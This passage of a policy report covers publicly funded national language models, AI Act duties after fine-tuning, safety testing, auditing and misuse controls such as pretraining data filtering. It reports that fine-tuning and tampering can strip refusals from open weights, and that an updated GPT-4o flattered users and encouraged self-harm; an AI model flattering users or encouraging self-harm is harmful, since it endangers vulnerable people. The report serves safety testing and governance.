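The last explanation suggests that screening the training data could help. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers made a model less safe by training it on harmless examples whose internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes a way to score the risk of each training example, so a company could remove the riskiest before training.

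*Unforgotten Safety* tests methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network something new without making it forget what it learned before. One common method mixes a sample of the original training examples into the new data. A company can do this only if the developer has released some of its safety examples on terms that allow commercial use. Publishing only the weights lets people adapt the model but gives them no obvious way to repair any damage to its safety.

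### Who is responsible after a change

Under the AI Act, someone who adapts another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission presumes that it is when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Many firms won't know how much computing the original model took. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a firm that can't estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. Above the threshold, the original developer and the modifier may both have duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits the modifier's duties to its own change.

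The threshold applies only to parties acting independently of the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If a ministry is the provider and hires a contractor to fine-tune its model, the ministry therefore remains responsible for the result.

It therefore matters who the provider is. Freshfields says that when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself. NASK leads the alliance behind the current PLLuM models, but the AI Accountability Lab's *PLLuM 2512 Base* lists the digital ministry as the provider of the latest 12B base model. The lab's description is not a legal ruling, and the ministry may not be a provider at all, since PLLuM's further training probably falls below the threshold.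 The funding agreement should name the body that will answer the regulator's questions.

A computing threshold is also a poor guide to safety. The Commission chose it to identify changes to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold. A firm can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing, so the rules for general-purpose models usually don't require anyone to test the adapted version again.

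The firm is still the provider of the AI system it builds around the model, and it must meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems if its product falls into that class. Contracts and ordinary liability law determine who pays if the product harms someone. The Apache licence gives the firm almost no claim against the model's developers.

### A small firm adapts a 12-billion-parameter model

Suppose a Polish firm with ten employees wants to sell housing associations an assistant that drafts replies to tenants. It chooses PLLuM-12B-chat-2512, which Featherless' *PLLuM 12B chat 2512* (2026) lists under Apache 2.0. Choosing the "chat" version over the "instruct" version matters because, although both would write good letters, PLLuM's previous-generation "instruct" models gave unsafe answers to most harmful prompts.

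The firm has 10,000 old letters with replies, averaging 1,000 tokens a pair, and goes through them three times in training. That is 30 million tokens. The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates based on a model's architecture, and the usual rule is six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 12 billion × 30 million ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², some 15,000 times the firm's training compute. To reach it, the firm would have to train on about 460 billion tokens, more than three times PLLuM's whole Polish research corpus. So the firm doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model, and it should keep this calculation in case a customer asks.

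It then has to check what its letters do to the model's safety:

1. It removes tenants' personal details from the letters, and any replies that it wouldn't want the model to imitate.
2. It tests the original model on NASK's published sample prompts, after checking their licence, and on about 200 prompts of its own. These should include a tenant who mentions suicide, a landlord who wants to get round eviction law and an angry neighbour who asks for someone's address.
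3. It mixes preferred answers from the public PLLuM pairs into the training data, and adds a few hundred careful answers about housing. The public pairs contain too few attacks to be enough alone.
4. It repeats the tests on the adapted model, with the same prompts and settings.
5. It adds a filter whose licence allows commercial use, which rules out NASK's classifier.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If 4 of NASK's 428 harmful prompts succeed before training, the rate is about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.4%. A rise to 6 after training might be chance, but a rise to 20 would mean the training had made the model less safe, and the firm should add more safety examples or train for less time.

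It should also count needless refusals, because a model that won't discuss rent arrears is useless to a housing association. A Polish speaker still has to read the answers, since automatic judges can miss subtle faults.

The contract with each association should specify who reads the drafts before they go out, who receives complaints and who can switch the assistant off. For the first few months, a staff member should approve every letter. A tenant who gets a dangerous or false reply will complain to the association, which will take the complaint to the firm.

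## Deciding what outsiders may inspect

The Polish firm in the last example could test PLLuM before and after its own training because it had the weights. Others have reasons to inspect a public model too. A data protection authority may want to know whether the training text contained medical records, and a ministry may want evidence that a model works before buying a licence. How much they can find out depends on what the developer released and whether the licence lets them inspect it.

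### What an auditor can check

Suppose a resident complains that a town's chatbot told a stranger about the resident's illness, and the town asks an auditor to investigate.

If the model is hosted-only, the auditor can only ask it questions and record the answers. The operator may have changed the model since the complaint, which is hard to detect from outside.

With the weights, the auditor can run the exact version the town used, switch off the randomness in its answers and try a thousand variations of the stranger's question. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity while it answers. But they may still be unable to tell whether the model learned about the illness from its training text or made it up.

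With access to the training data as well, the auditor can search it for the resident's name. If the name appears beside the illness on an old forum page, the developer has a privacy problem. The filtering code may show why the page wasn't removed.

Open training data also helps auditors check a model's test scores. They can search the text for benchmark questions, because a model trained on those questions may have memorised the answers.

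The table builds on a comparison by Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an analysis from ETH Zurich.

| Check | Hosted-only | Weights-only | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same test on the same version later | Only if the operator keeps that version | Yes | Yes |
| Internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyrighted text and personal data | Only what the model repeats | Only what the model repeats | Yes, by searching the data |
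| Benchmark questions in the training text | No | Hard to show | Yes, by searching the data |
| How the developer filtered the data | No | No | Yes, by reading the code |
| Proof that the weights came from that data | No | No | No |

Publishing the training data creates legal risk, because a lawyer looking for grounds to sue can search it as easily as an auditor can. Zingg and colleagues link this risk to a decline in open training data. A project that can't publish its text could let auditors search it on the project's own machines, but only if its agreements with data owners allow this. Norway's agreement with Kopinor bars the National Library from sharing the newspaper text with third parties, so a developer negotiating a similar deal should ask for an exception for auditors.

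### Permission to test

Suppose a hospital pays a consultancy to test one of PLLuM's non-commercial models. Whether CC BY-NC 4.0 allows this depends on the purpose of the use, and the consultancy's purpose is to earn its fee. A careful consultancy would turn down the job or ask the consortium first. A university could run the same tests for a research paper without asking, but the hospital can't tell a university what to study or when to finish.

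Other terms can stop an audit, or at least make an auditor nervous:

- Motif requires written permission for any commercial use, so it can refuse a paid auditor it doesn't like.
- LG's EXAONE 1.2-NC licence allows only research and education, and its ban on deriving the model's structure could cover a technical audit.
- Under the licence on the first K-EXAONE, an auditor with embarrassing findings could lose the right to use the model while arguing about whether the tests counted as banned reverse engineering.
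- The terms for the hosted version of Jais ban bypassing the safety measures, although trying to bypass them is the normal way to find out whether they work.
- Sweden's GPT-SW3 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *AI Sweden's LLM AI Model License Agreement*, allows use only within an acceptable use policy. An auditor who wants to see whether the model refuses to write abuse should read that policy first.

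Apache 2.0 has no such limits. But the indemnity in the Apertus policy also binds an audit firm that accepts it, and the firm's insurer may object.

Regulators depend less on the licence. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. A hospital, a newspaper or a town council has no such power, so a project that wants them to be able to hire an auditor should give permission in the release terms:

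> Anyone may test the model, examine how it works and publish the results, whether or not somebody pays them. This includes tests meant to make the model fail. The developer will not end a licence or close an account because of the results.

A developer can add this permission to a non-commercial licence without opening the model to other commercial uses. The operator of a hosted release may reasonably ask auditors to register first, so it can tell them apart from people trying to misuse the service.

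### Publishing everything doesn't prove where the weights came from

Zingg and colleagues argue that even if a project publishes its weights, data and code and lets anyone test them, outsiders can't confirm that the weights came from that data.

Anyone can check that an open-source program matches its published source code by compiling the code and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the program they downloaded. To check a language model the same way, they would have to train it again, and they would almost certainly get different weights, even if they used the same data and the developer had reported the training honestly. Training spreads the arithmetic over many chips, and small rounding differences, which depend on the order in which the chips combine their results, grow over millions of steps.

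Few people could afford to repeat a large training run. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours, which would cost €12 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour. Repeating a smaller model would cost less. GPT-NL's slides from March 2026 list 88 GPUs and about a month and a half for each of three passes through the data, or roughly 290,000 GPU hours in total. That would cost about €600,000 at the same price. A government could pay that, but the repeated run still wouldn't produce matching weights.

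Zingg and colleagues set out how much a user has to take on trust in each case:

| | Closed model | Fully transparent model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has to trust | That the service runs the advertised model, that training was safe, and that updates don't change its behaviour | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that nobody hid anything harmful in the data | Little in principle; in practice, the reviewers and the tools that build the program |
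| The user can check | Answers, benchmark scores, and signs that the operator has swapped the model | All of that, plus the files' integrity, the code, the data and the weights; can also repeat parts of the training | The code itself, and that the program matches it |
| A dishonest developer has to get past | Complaints, safety tests and any audits the law requires | All of that, plus inspection of the data, code and weights | Code reviewers and automated checks |

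The analysis lists Apertus 1.5 as fully transparent, so the criticism applies to a model that the researchers' own university, ETH Zurich, co-develops.

#### Possible remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to connect weights to data, and Zingg and colleagues find that none is ready for the largest models:

- In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps a record of the training that a checker can partly re-run. Other researchers have shown that these records aren't reliable enough.
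- A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that the developer ran the training as described. Producing one costs too much.
- Verifiable training lets a checker reproduce a run efficiently enough to confirm it. It has worked for models of about 1 billion parameters, but the checker needs a lot of computing.
- In attested training, a protected area of the chip signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. So far it works for small models and for fine-tuning. Users no longer have to trust the developer about the training, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection. The public can check the record only if the data, code and weights are all public.

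Until one of these works at full size, saved copies of the weights from partway through training are the most useful thing a project can add. An auditor could start from one copy, train briefly on the stated data and see whether the result is close to the next copy. This checks only part of the run, and only approximately.

Training logs help too. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reports that the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released logs with its Prelude 9B model in December 2026, along with the weights, training code and much of the data.

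Many public models train on public supercomputers, so governments may also be able to check training in a way that most users cannot. The computing centre could record digital fingerprints of the data and code at the start and of the weights at the end. Someone independent would have to keep the records, though, because a centre such as CSCS in Switzerland is a partner in the model it trains.

#### How much this matters

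For many audits, the lack of proof that a developer published its actual training data matters only when the auditor finds nothing. A publisher that finds its articles in the published data has strong evidence that the developer used them, because a developer has no reason to invent an infringement. If the publisher doesn't find them, the developer may still have trained on them and left them out of the published data.

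Zingg and colleagues warn governments that an official auditor might approve data and code that the developer never used for the model in question. People tend to trust government approval, so an auditor should write "the published data contains no newspaper text", not "the model learned from no newspaper text".

Another objection is that openness keeps developers honest, because publishing a false dataset is risky even if discovery is unlikely. Zingg and colleagues answer that a rule nobody can check deters less. That seems right for a company in a hostile country, but it is less convincing for a university consortium with dozens of staff, any of whom could expose the lie.

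A developer may not know everything about its own training data. Models often learn partly from text that another model wrote, and that model's developer may have published nothing about how it was trained.

### Testing Amália as a research instrument

Portugal's Amália, released on 1 July 2026 with open weights, data and code under Apache 2.0, is an example of what openness makes possible. That month, Pita (2026) tested in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* whether social scientists could rely on the model to classify Portuguese text.

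The task came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgements into types such as care, loyalty and authority. The model had to decide whether a Reddit comment expressed a view about authority. To count, a comment has to take a stance on obedience or order, or judge whether somebody is fit to hold power. Mentioning a president or disagreeing with a policy isn't enough. Pita started with 748 English comments that trained people had already classified, then used other AI models to adapt them into European Portuguese, with human checks.

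Each model classified the comments in two ways. First it read all the instructions and gave one answer. Then it answered short yes-or-no questions separately, and a fixed rule combined the answers. A comment counted if it referred to an authority and either took a stance on obedience or judged the person in power. It also counted if it took a position on hierarchy or tradition as values.

Pita scored both methods with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses comments or picks out wrong ones. The difference between the two scores is the "recovery gap". A large gap means the model often agrees with people but can't reach the same answers through the steps in the theory.

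Pita registered the predictions publicly after a pilot on 300 comments and before any model had classified the other 448. A gap of 0.10 or more would count as open, and one below 0.05 as closed. On the 448 comments, Amália's gap was 0.358 with Portuguese instructions (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434) and 0.436 with English instructions. Pita had also predicted that the gap would be smaller with Portuguese instructions. It was smaller by 0.078, but the interval for that difference ran from -0.008 to 0.163, so the difference may be due to chance.

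The scores for all 748 comments include two larger models, a comparison that was not part of the registered test:

| Model | Instructions | One answer | Step by step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amália, 9 billion parameters | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Amália, 9 billion parameters | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

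Amália came within six points of much larger models when it gave a single answer, but scored only about half as high when it worked step by step. GPT-OSS scored nearly the same both ways on the same Portuguese text, so the translation probably didn't cause Amália's lower step-by-step score.

There are two possible explanations for the gap. Amália may be relying on surface clues, such as anger near a politician's name. A panel of AI readers looked at 46 comments that Amália had picked out but every human annotator had rejected, and attributed 36 of the errors to such clues. Or Amália may be bad at the short questions, which Pita refined on English text and didn't adjust for such a small model. It found an authority in only 17.9% of the comments, although about half of them express a view about authority. The study gives stronger evidence that Amália can't do the task in steps than it does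 for why its single answers are often right.

It also covers only one concept and one kind of text. Pita still recommends Amália for a first sorting that people then review.

#### What openness contributed

Pita separates three kinds of trust. A model earns operational trust by following instructions and being open to inspection, and performance trust by agreeing with trained people. It earns epistemic trust only if it reaches its answers for reasons the theory recognises. In Pita's view, a national, open model makes it possible to test for epistemic trust but doesn't supply it.

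The table supports this. GPT-OSS did best on the step-by-step test, although OpenAI published its weights but not its training data. Amália was the most open of the three models and did worst.

Openness made the test cheap. The whole study took about €30 and 90 minutes of a native speaker's reading, while the model's initial budget was €5.5 million. The test needed the weights but not the training data, and it didn't depend on where the weights came from, so the problem Zingg and colleagues describe hardly affects it.

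The data would help in finding the cause. Google's Gemma 3 generated most of the text in Amália's Portuguese fine-tuning examples, so they are an obvious possible cause. But Pita had no copy of the model from before fine-tuning for comparison. A funder can avoid this problem by requiring the developer to publish that version too.

### How national models score on openness

The European Open Source AI Index is a database run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who introduced it, argue that a yes-or-no answer to whether a model is open isn't useful, because openness comes in degrees and has several parts. The index's readme, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, lists 14 features, each of which raters mark as open, partial or closed. A project gets full marks for licensing only if approved open-source licences also cover its data and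 training code. An Apache 2.0 licence on the weights alone gets partial credit.

The European Open Source AI Index has separate entries for *EuroLLM*, *Minerva*, *Teuken* and *GPT-SW3*. The table combines them with the Apertus entry and each model's place in the August 2026 list, which ranks more than 120 systems from most to least open.

| Model | Place | Licence on the weights | Training data | Training code | Datasheet |
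|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version (Switzerland) | 2 | Apache 2.0 | Published | Several repositories | Yes |
| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | 14 | Apache 2.0 | Described with versions; fine-tuning data published | Uses a public framework | None found |
| Minerva-7B (Italy) | 19 | Apache 2.0 | Mixture listed; the selected text isn't published | None, only a broad description | None |
| Teuken-7B (Germany) | 23 | Apache 2.0 | Sources described; no filtered dataset | One script, hard to find | None |
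| GPT-SW3 (Sweden) | 39 | Own licence, not an approved open-source one | Sources and selection described at length | Uses a public framework | Yes, extensive |

A model's licence is a poor guide to how much an outsider can inspect. Four of the five models have the same licence, but an auditor could learn far more about Apertus than about Minerva. GPT-SW3 has the most restrictive licence in the table but some of the best data documentation.

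An auditor should read the individual entries and not rely on the ranking. A model can rank higher because it has a peer-reviewed paper or a convenient download package, neither of which helps to trace personal data. GPT-SW3 has no paper or preprint, which counts against it. The list can also lag behind releases. In late August it still rated the first Apertus, although version 1.5 had come out in July, and it included neither PLLuM nor Amália.

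#### Teuken's "open source" label

The German economics ministry gave about €15 million to OpenGPT-X, the consortium that developed Teuken and presented it as open source. In May 2025, Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025) tried to trace Teuken's training data for the index.

Part of Teuken's training data was a public web collection, which was easy to find. The rest was a private dataset, available only on request. Its listed sources included a dead link, a Swiss legal collection that required a University of Zurich account, and links to whole websites instead of datasets. Newspapers had been removed from a Norwegian collection after Teuken's release. The consortium had also changed the balance of languages before training without explaining how, so even a complete list of sources would not have been enough to rebuild the dataset.

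Some of the traceable sources had restrictive licences, and it wasn't possible to tell whether their text had gone into the published models. A company that chose Teuken for its Apache licence had to rely on the consortium's assurance that the terms on the training text permitted that licence.

Blankvoort and Jitsev also couldn't find the training code. By spring 2026 the index had located a training script in the consortium's copy of another project's software. The consortium may have published it all along, but a file that two specialists can't find isn't much use to an auditor. Before paying the last instalment, a funder can ask somebody outside the project to find every promised file, starting from the model's download page.

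#### When a new version becomes harder to inspect

Singapore's SEA-LION became less open between its first and third versions. Zingg and colleagues classify the first as having open weights and open data, but the third as having open weights only. The third version builds on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and Meta and Google haven't published those models' data.

Spain's ALIA has open weights and training code but closed data. The South Korean company Naver publishes the weights of one of its HyperCLOVA X models and keeps another fully closed. An official who reads that a project is "open" should find out which models and which components are open.

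### GPT-NL's closed testing phase

By late 2026, the Dutch project GPT-NL had spent public money for three years on a model that the public couldn't test, because TNO gives the weights only to selected organisations.

Outsiders have had to rely on what the project chose to publish. According to Open Future, TNO put its benchmark results in a technical document in late 2025 without drawing attention to them. The weak scores got wider attention only when Rijgersberg, a former project leader, analysed them the following June. Outsiders should be able to understand a public model's results without a former insider's help.

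The project has reasonable arguments for its caution. TNO wants to keep track of who has the model, and it promised publishers technical safeguards for their archives. If anyone could download the model, TNO couldn't recall the copies. A model in testing also has faults that the developers expect to fix. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) describes the pilots as a way to test the model and develop it further.

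These reasons justify limiting who holds the weights, but not keeping inspectors out. TNO could license the model to an independent university laboratory, or let auditors run tests on TNO's own machines, and still know who had every copy. The publishers' text could stay private, as long as an auditor could search it under supervision. Zingg and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for closed models, where the developer gives a government auditor private access and accepts unannounced checks.

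The most informative public test of GPT-NL may be the pilot with Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use. The pilot is meant to find out whether GPT-NL answers residents better than the models in use now. Gem handled close to 70,000 conversations in 2024, according to Computer Weekly. Security Delta reports that ICTU, a public IT organisation, expected to share the pilot's results after the summer of 2026.

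Those results would need to include the questions, the scoring method and the scores of at least one free model, such as Apertus, to be useful to an outsider. The interior ministry is paying for some of the pilots, so it can make publication a condition, and should do so before other ministries decide whether to buy licences.

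## Deciding how misuse will be limited

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can do very little if an auditor finds that the model helps people write scam letters or cause worse harm. A funder therefore has to choose its controls before release, knowing that some of them will stop working afterwards.

| Control | When it acts | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Before training | Mostly survives, though further training can restore the knowledge |
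| Testing | Before release | Can't call back copies |
| Registering downloaders | At download | Fails when one of them shares a copy |
| Clauses that forbid named uses | After somebody finds a breach | Still apply on paper, but are hard to enforce |
| A hosted service that logs, refuses and suspends | During every request | Affects only people who use the service |

Safety training isn't in the table because people can remove it from published weights. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without separate filters such as PLLuM's Guard.

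*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

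### Testing and staged release

Testing can prevent a bad release only if someone has the power to act on the results. A developer with a launch date has a reason to interpret borderline results favorably, so the funding agreement should name an outside tester and specify who decides whether the model is released.

For a weights-only or fully open release, Casper and colleagues recommend testing the model both as finished and after tampering, because some downloaders will alter it. The testers can then compare the altered model with the strongest one that anybody can already download. If the altered model would help a wrongdoer no more than that one does, publishing the national model adds little risk.

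A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. The agreement needs a publication date that applies unless the tester reports a problem of a kind listed in advance. Without that date, the hosted phase can become permanent.

### Registration

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to people it had approved. Copies soon appeared online. Joelle Pineau, a Meta AI director, conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" (The Verge Today). That March Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a repository, and GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 linked repositories (GitHub, 2023). The notice didn't apply to copies on other sites.

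The risk of a leak rises with the number of licensees. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights. With 20 licensees, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 1,000, it is over 99%. A controlled licence can therefore keep a model within a few laboratories, but it won't keep a model secret when thousands of companies use it.

Registration also lets the developer warn users about a fault. Each registered user has signed a contract, which makes it easier to hold them to the terms.

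### Why forbidden-use clauses are hard to enforce

A use-restricted licence relies on the developer to find people who break its terms and make them stop. The licence usually lists kinds of content users may not generate and fields in which they may not use the model, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that most clauses restricting how AI models are used would be hard to enforce in court, mainly because copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. If they are right, users never needed permission to copy the weights, so the threat of withdrawing it would not deter them.

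The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but it would face several obstacles:

- A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, the same gap that weakens the Apertus policy.
- In the United States, federal copyright law can override a contract that works like a private copyright, and the courts disagree about how far this goes. A narrow ban on harmful conduct has a better chance than a ban on training competing models.
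- The developer may struggle to prove a loss. A university that gives its model away would find it hard to put a price on a stranger's fake reviews.
- Many AI companies collect web pages against the wishes of the sites' owners, so they have little interest in persuading judges to enforce terms of use strictly.

American hacking law doesn't help much either. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that misusing a computer system people are lawfully allowed to access doesn't by itself break the main federal hacking law. Henderson and Lemley conclude that someone who strips the safeguards from weights they were free to download probably isn't hacking.

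Some of these obstacles are smaller for a European public project. The conflict between federal copyright and state contract law is specific to the United States. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law didn't stop the airline Ryanair from using a contract to restrict use of a database that neither copyright nor the database right protected. A project that has respected publishers' opt-outs would also be a more sympathetic claimant than a company that hasn't. The project would still have to find the offender and show that the offender had agreed to the terms.

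#### What developers have done about breaches

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, developers had suspended accounts on hosted services, but none had sued for damages or a court order to stop the misuse. One clear opportunity was Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. Its terms would rule out making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users made them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that offered such images, but relied on the law rather than the model's licence.

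Meta has since gone further than most developers. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta sent a legal notice to an open-source project in 2026 over models derived from Llama, and that the project removed those models from every repository it controlled. According to AI Productivity, the full legal claims aren't public, so the notice may not have been based on a forbidden use.

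Meta got results from both notices without a judge's ruling. A public project can do the same, since a website or volunteer will often find it easier to remove a file than to argue. But removing the file doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### Licence drift

Licence terms also disappear as people build on each other's work. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for software projects that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models and kept the 136,375 whose code ran the model.

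Researchers compared licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application. They counted a conflict in 35.5% of them, nearly always because the application had a permissive licence and the model didn't. Most AI-specific licences restrict use, but only 0.4% of links from models with an AI-specific licence led to an application that also had one.

The 35.5% is a rate of licence conflicts, not of misuse. A program's licence normally covers the program's own code, but Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict because many AI licences require applications to carry the model's terms, whatever licence the code has. The figure was 3.2% when they used the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which leaves out such conditions, and 1.1% when they used a table from an earlier study.

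They also found that 81.5% of projects using closed models through an API had permissive licences, which supports a cautious reading. Most of those developers presumably meant to license only their own code, and many people who build on Llama probably think of their licences in the same way.

The loss of the terms still matters, because someone who picks up the application may never learn that some uses of the model inside it are forbidden. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application, and found that AI-specific licences carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases. The code model StarCoder has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known licence had dropped it.

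The 4.2% and the earlier 0.4% come from different samples, and the 4.2% covers only models that list their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Neither figure shows how often people broke a ban, because the researchers tracked licence labels, not what people did with the models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that nobody yet has a good way to measure how often bans are broken.

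### The case for keeping some clauses

Companies with lawyers do read licences. The law firm Cooley's guide for businesses, *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), treats the licence as the first legal question about an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. Henderson and Lemley agree that clauses may influence corporate users, who would rather avoid a long lawsuit even if they might win. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that a court wouldn't enforce.

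However, companies don't always comply. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two lapses in March 2026. The coding tool Cursor released a feature built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file. Both firms failed to give proper attribution, even though that is much easier than obeying a ban on certain uses. People noticed these lapses, but they are less likely to notice a criminal running a model on a private machine.

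Supporters also value use-restriction clauses as a public statement of what a developer considers unacceptable. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published this argument in an account of the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a French public supercomputer. The account describes open licences as social institutions that set norms in a community. The BLOOM licence was the basis for other use-restricted licences, including Stable Diffusion's, so a publicly funded model influenced the terms other developers wrote.

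A licence clause against misuse may mostly stop people who meant no harm, because a fraudster would ignore it. Some licences restrict medical uses, for example, and a careful hospital would obey them. Henderson and Lemley think that blanket bans on AI diagnosis could harm society if they spread.

A funder that wants misuse clauses should therefore keep the list short and specific, and forbid conduct rather than whole fields of work. It also needs somebody to receive complaints and send notices, a duty that Norway's National Library accepted in its press agreement. Criminal law is a better tool for the worst uses because it also applies to people who never accepted the licence.

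### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. This suits a public release better than most other controls, because people who download the model can't switch it off.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on data with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter first checked every document against a list of specialist terms, and about 92% passed. A small classifier then judged whether each flagged document was really about the dangerous subject. In some versions, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

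The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the removed subject and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained them on that subject to see how long the gap would last. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Filtering 550 billion tokens took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,900 GPU hours. At that rate, filtering the 17 trillion tokens used to train Apertus 1.5 would take about 90,000 GPU hours. That would cost €180,000 at an assumed €2 an hour, which is small compared with the cost of training.

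Later work suggests that filtering training data may become more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was as weak on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation.

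#### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also think filtering works for precise knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. A filter therefore won't stop a model from writing insults or scam letters, which need no rare knowledge.

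The evidence is also limited because the models were small by current standards and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that filtering seemed ineffective in one study of gpt-oss, so the details of the method probably matter. They also say it is still unclear whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in computer security.

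The protection isn't permanent. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing it in one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would take less than $100 of computing. Getting suitable training text is harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless research material and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce. That expense would deter many people, but not a well-funded group with its own experts.

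#### What this means for a national project

A project can filter all of its model's training data only if it trains the model from scratch, as Apertus and GPT-NL do. PLLuM and SEA-LION start from other companies' weights, so their developers can filter only the text they add and depend on Mistral, Meta or Google to filter the rest.

A list of English terms will also miss the same knowledge in Polish or Korean, and many safety tools already work less well in languages other than English. A project would have to translate the list, train a classifier on local examples and pay specialists to check a sample of the text that the filters let through.

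Filtering also removes useful material. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of documents, many of them harmless. This loss could matter for a project that has little text in its language or wants a model for hospitals. The developers should test medical and scientific knowledge before and after filtering.

A fully open release can include a filtered dataset and the filtering code, but the developer should withhold the text it removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Publishing the removed documents together would save an attacker most of the work of collecting them.

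### How much risk a national model adds

A funder should ask what a model would let people do that they can't already do. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of 6 to 12 months.

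Most national models are weaker still, including the four that South Korea evaluated in August 2026 and Portugal's much smaller Amália. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to choose any of them, so withholding them would hurt local firms considerably without hindering attackers.

This reasoning has two weak points. If every developer excuses its release by pointing to the others, nobody is responsible for their combined effect. The comparison can also change, since a strong national model could become the best one available if the Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best weights. The funder should therefore make the comparison shortly before each release, not just once when it awards the money.

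A model's skill in a language can add a risk. A fraudster who writes to pensioners in Lao or Khmer may get better letters from SEA-LION than from a stronger global model. Henderson and Lemley point out that a scam email can look exactly like a real one, so refusals can't do much about this. Banks and police can warn people about such letters. Writing well in languages like Lao is the project's purpose, so this risk is rarely a reason to withhold the model.

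### Models that need tighter terms

The argument is much weaker for a model close to the frontier. South Korea's planned 4.7 trillion won programme aims to come near China's best open models. If it succeeds, its model could be among the most capable that anybody can download. Leading companies have said that their own models may be close to giving real help with biological weapons. A funder with that ambition should pay for filtering and for outside tests of a tampered version, and keep the right to delay publication.

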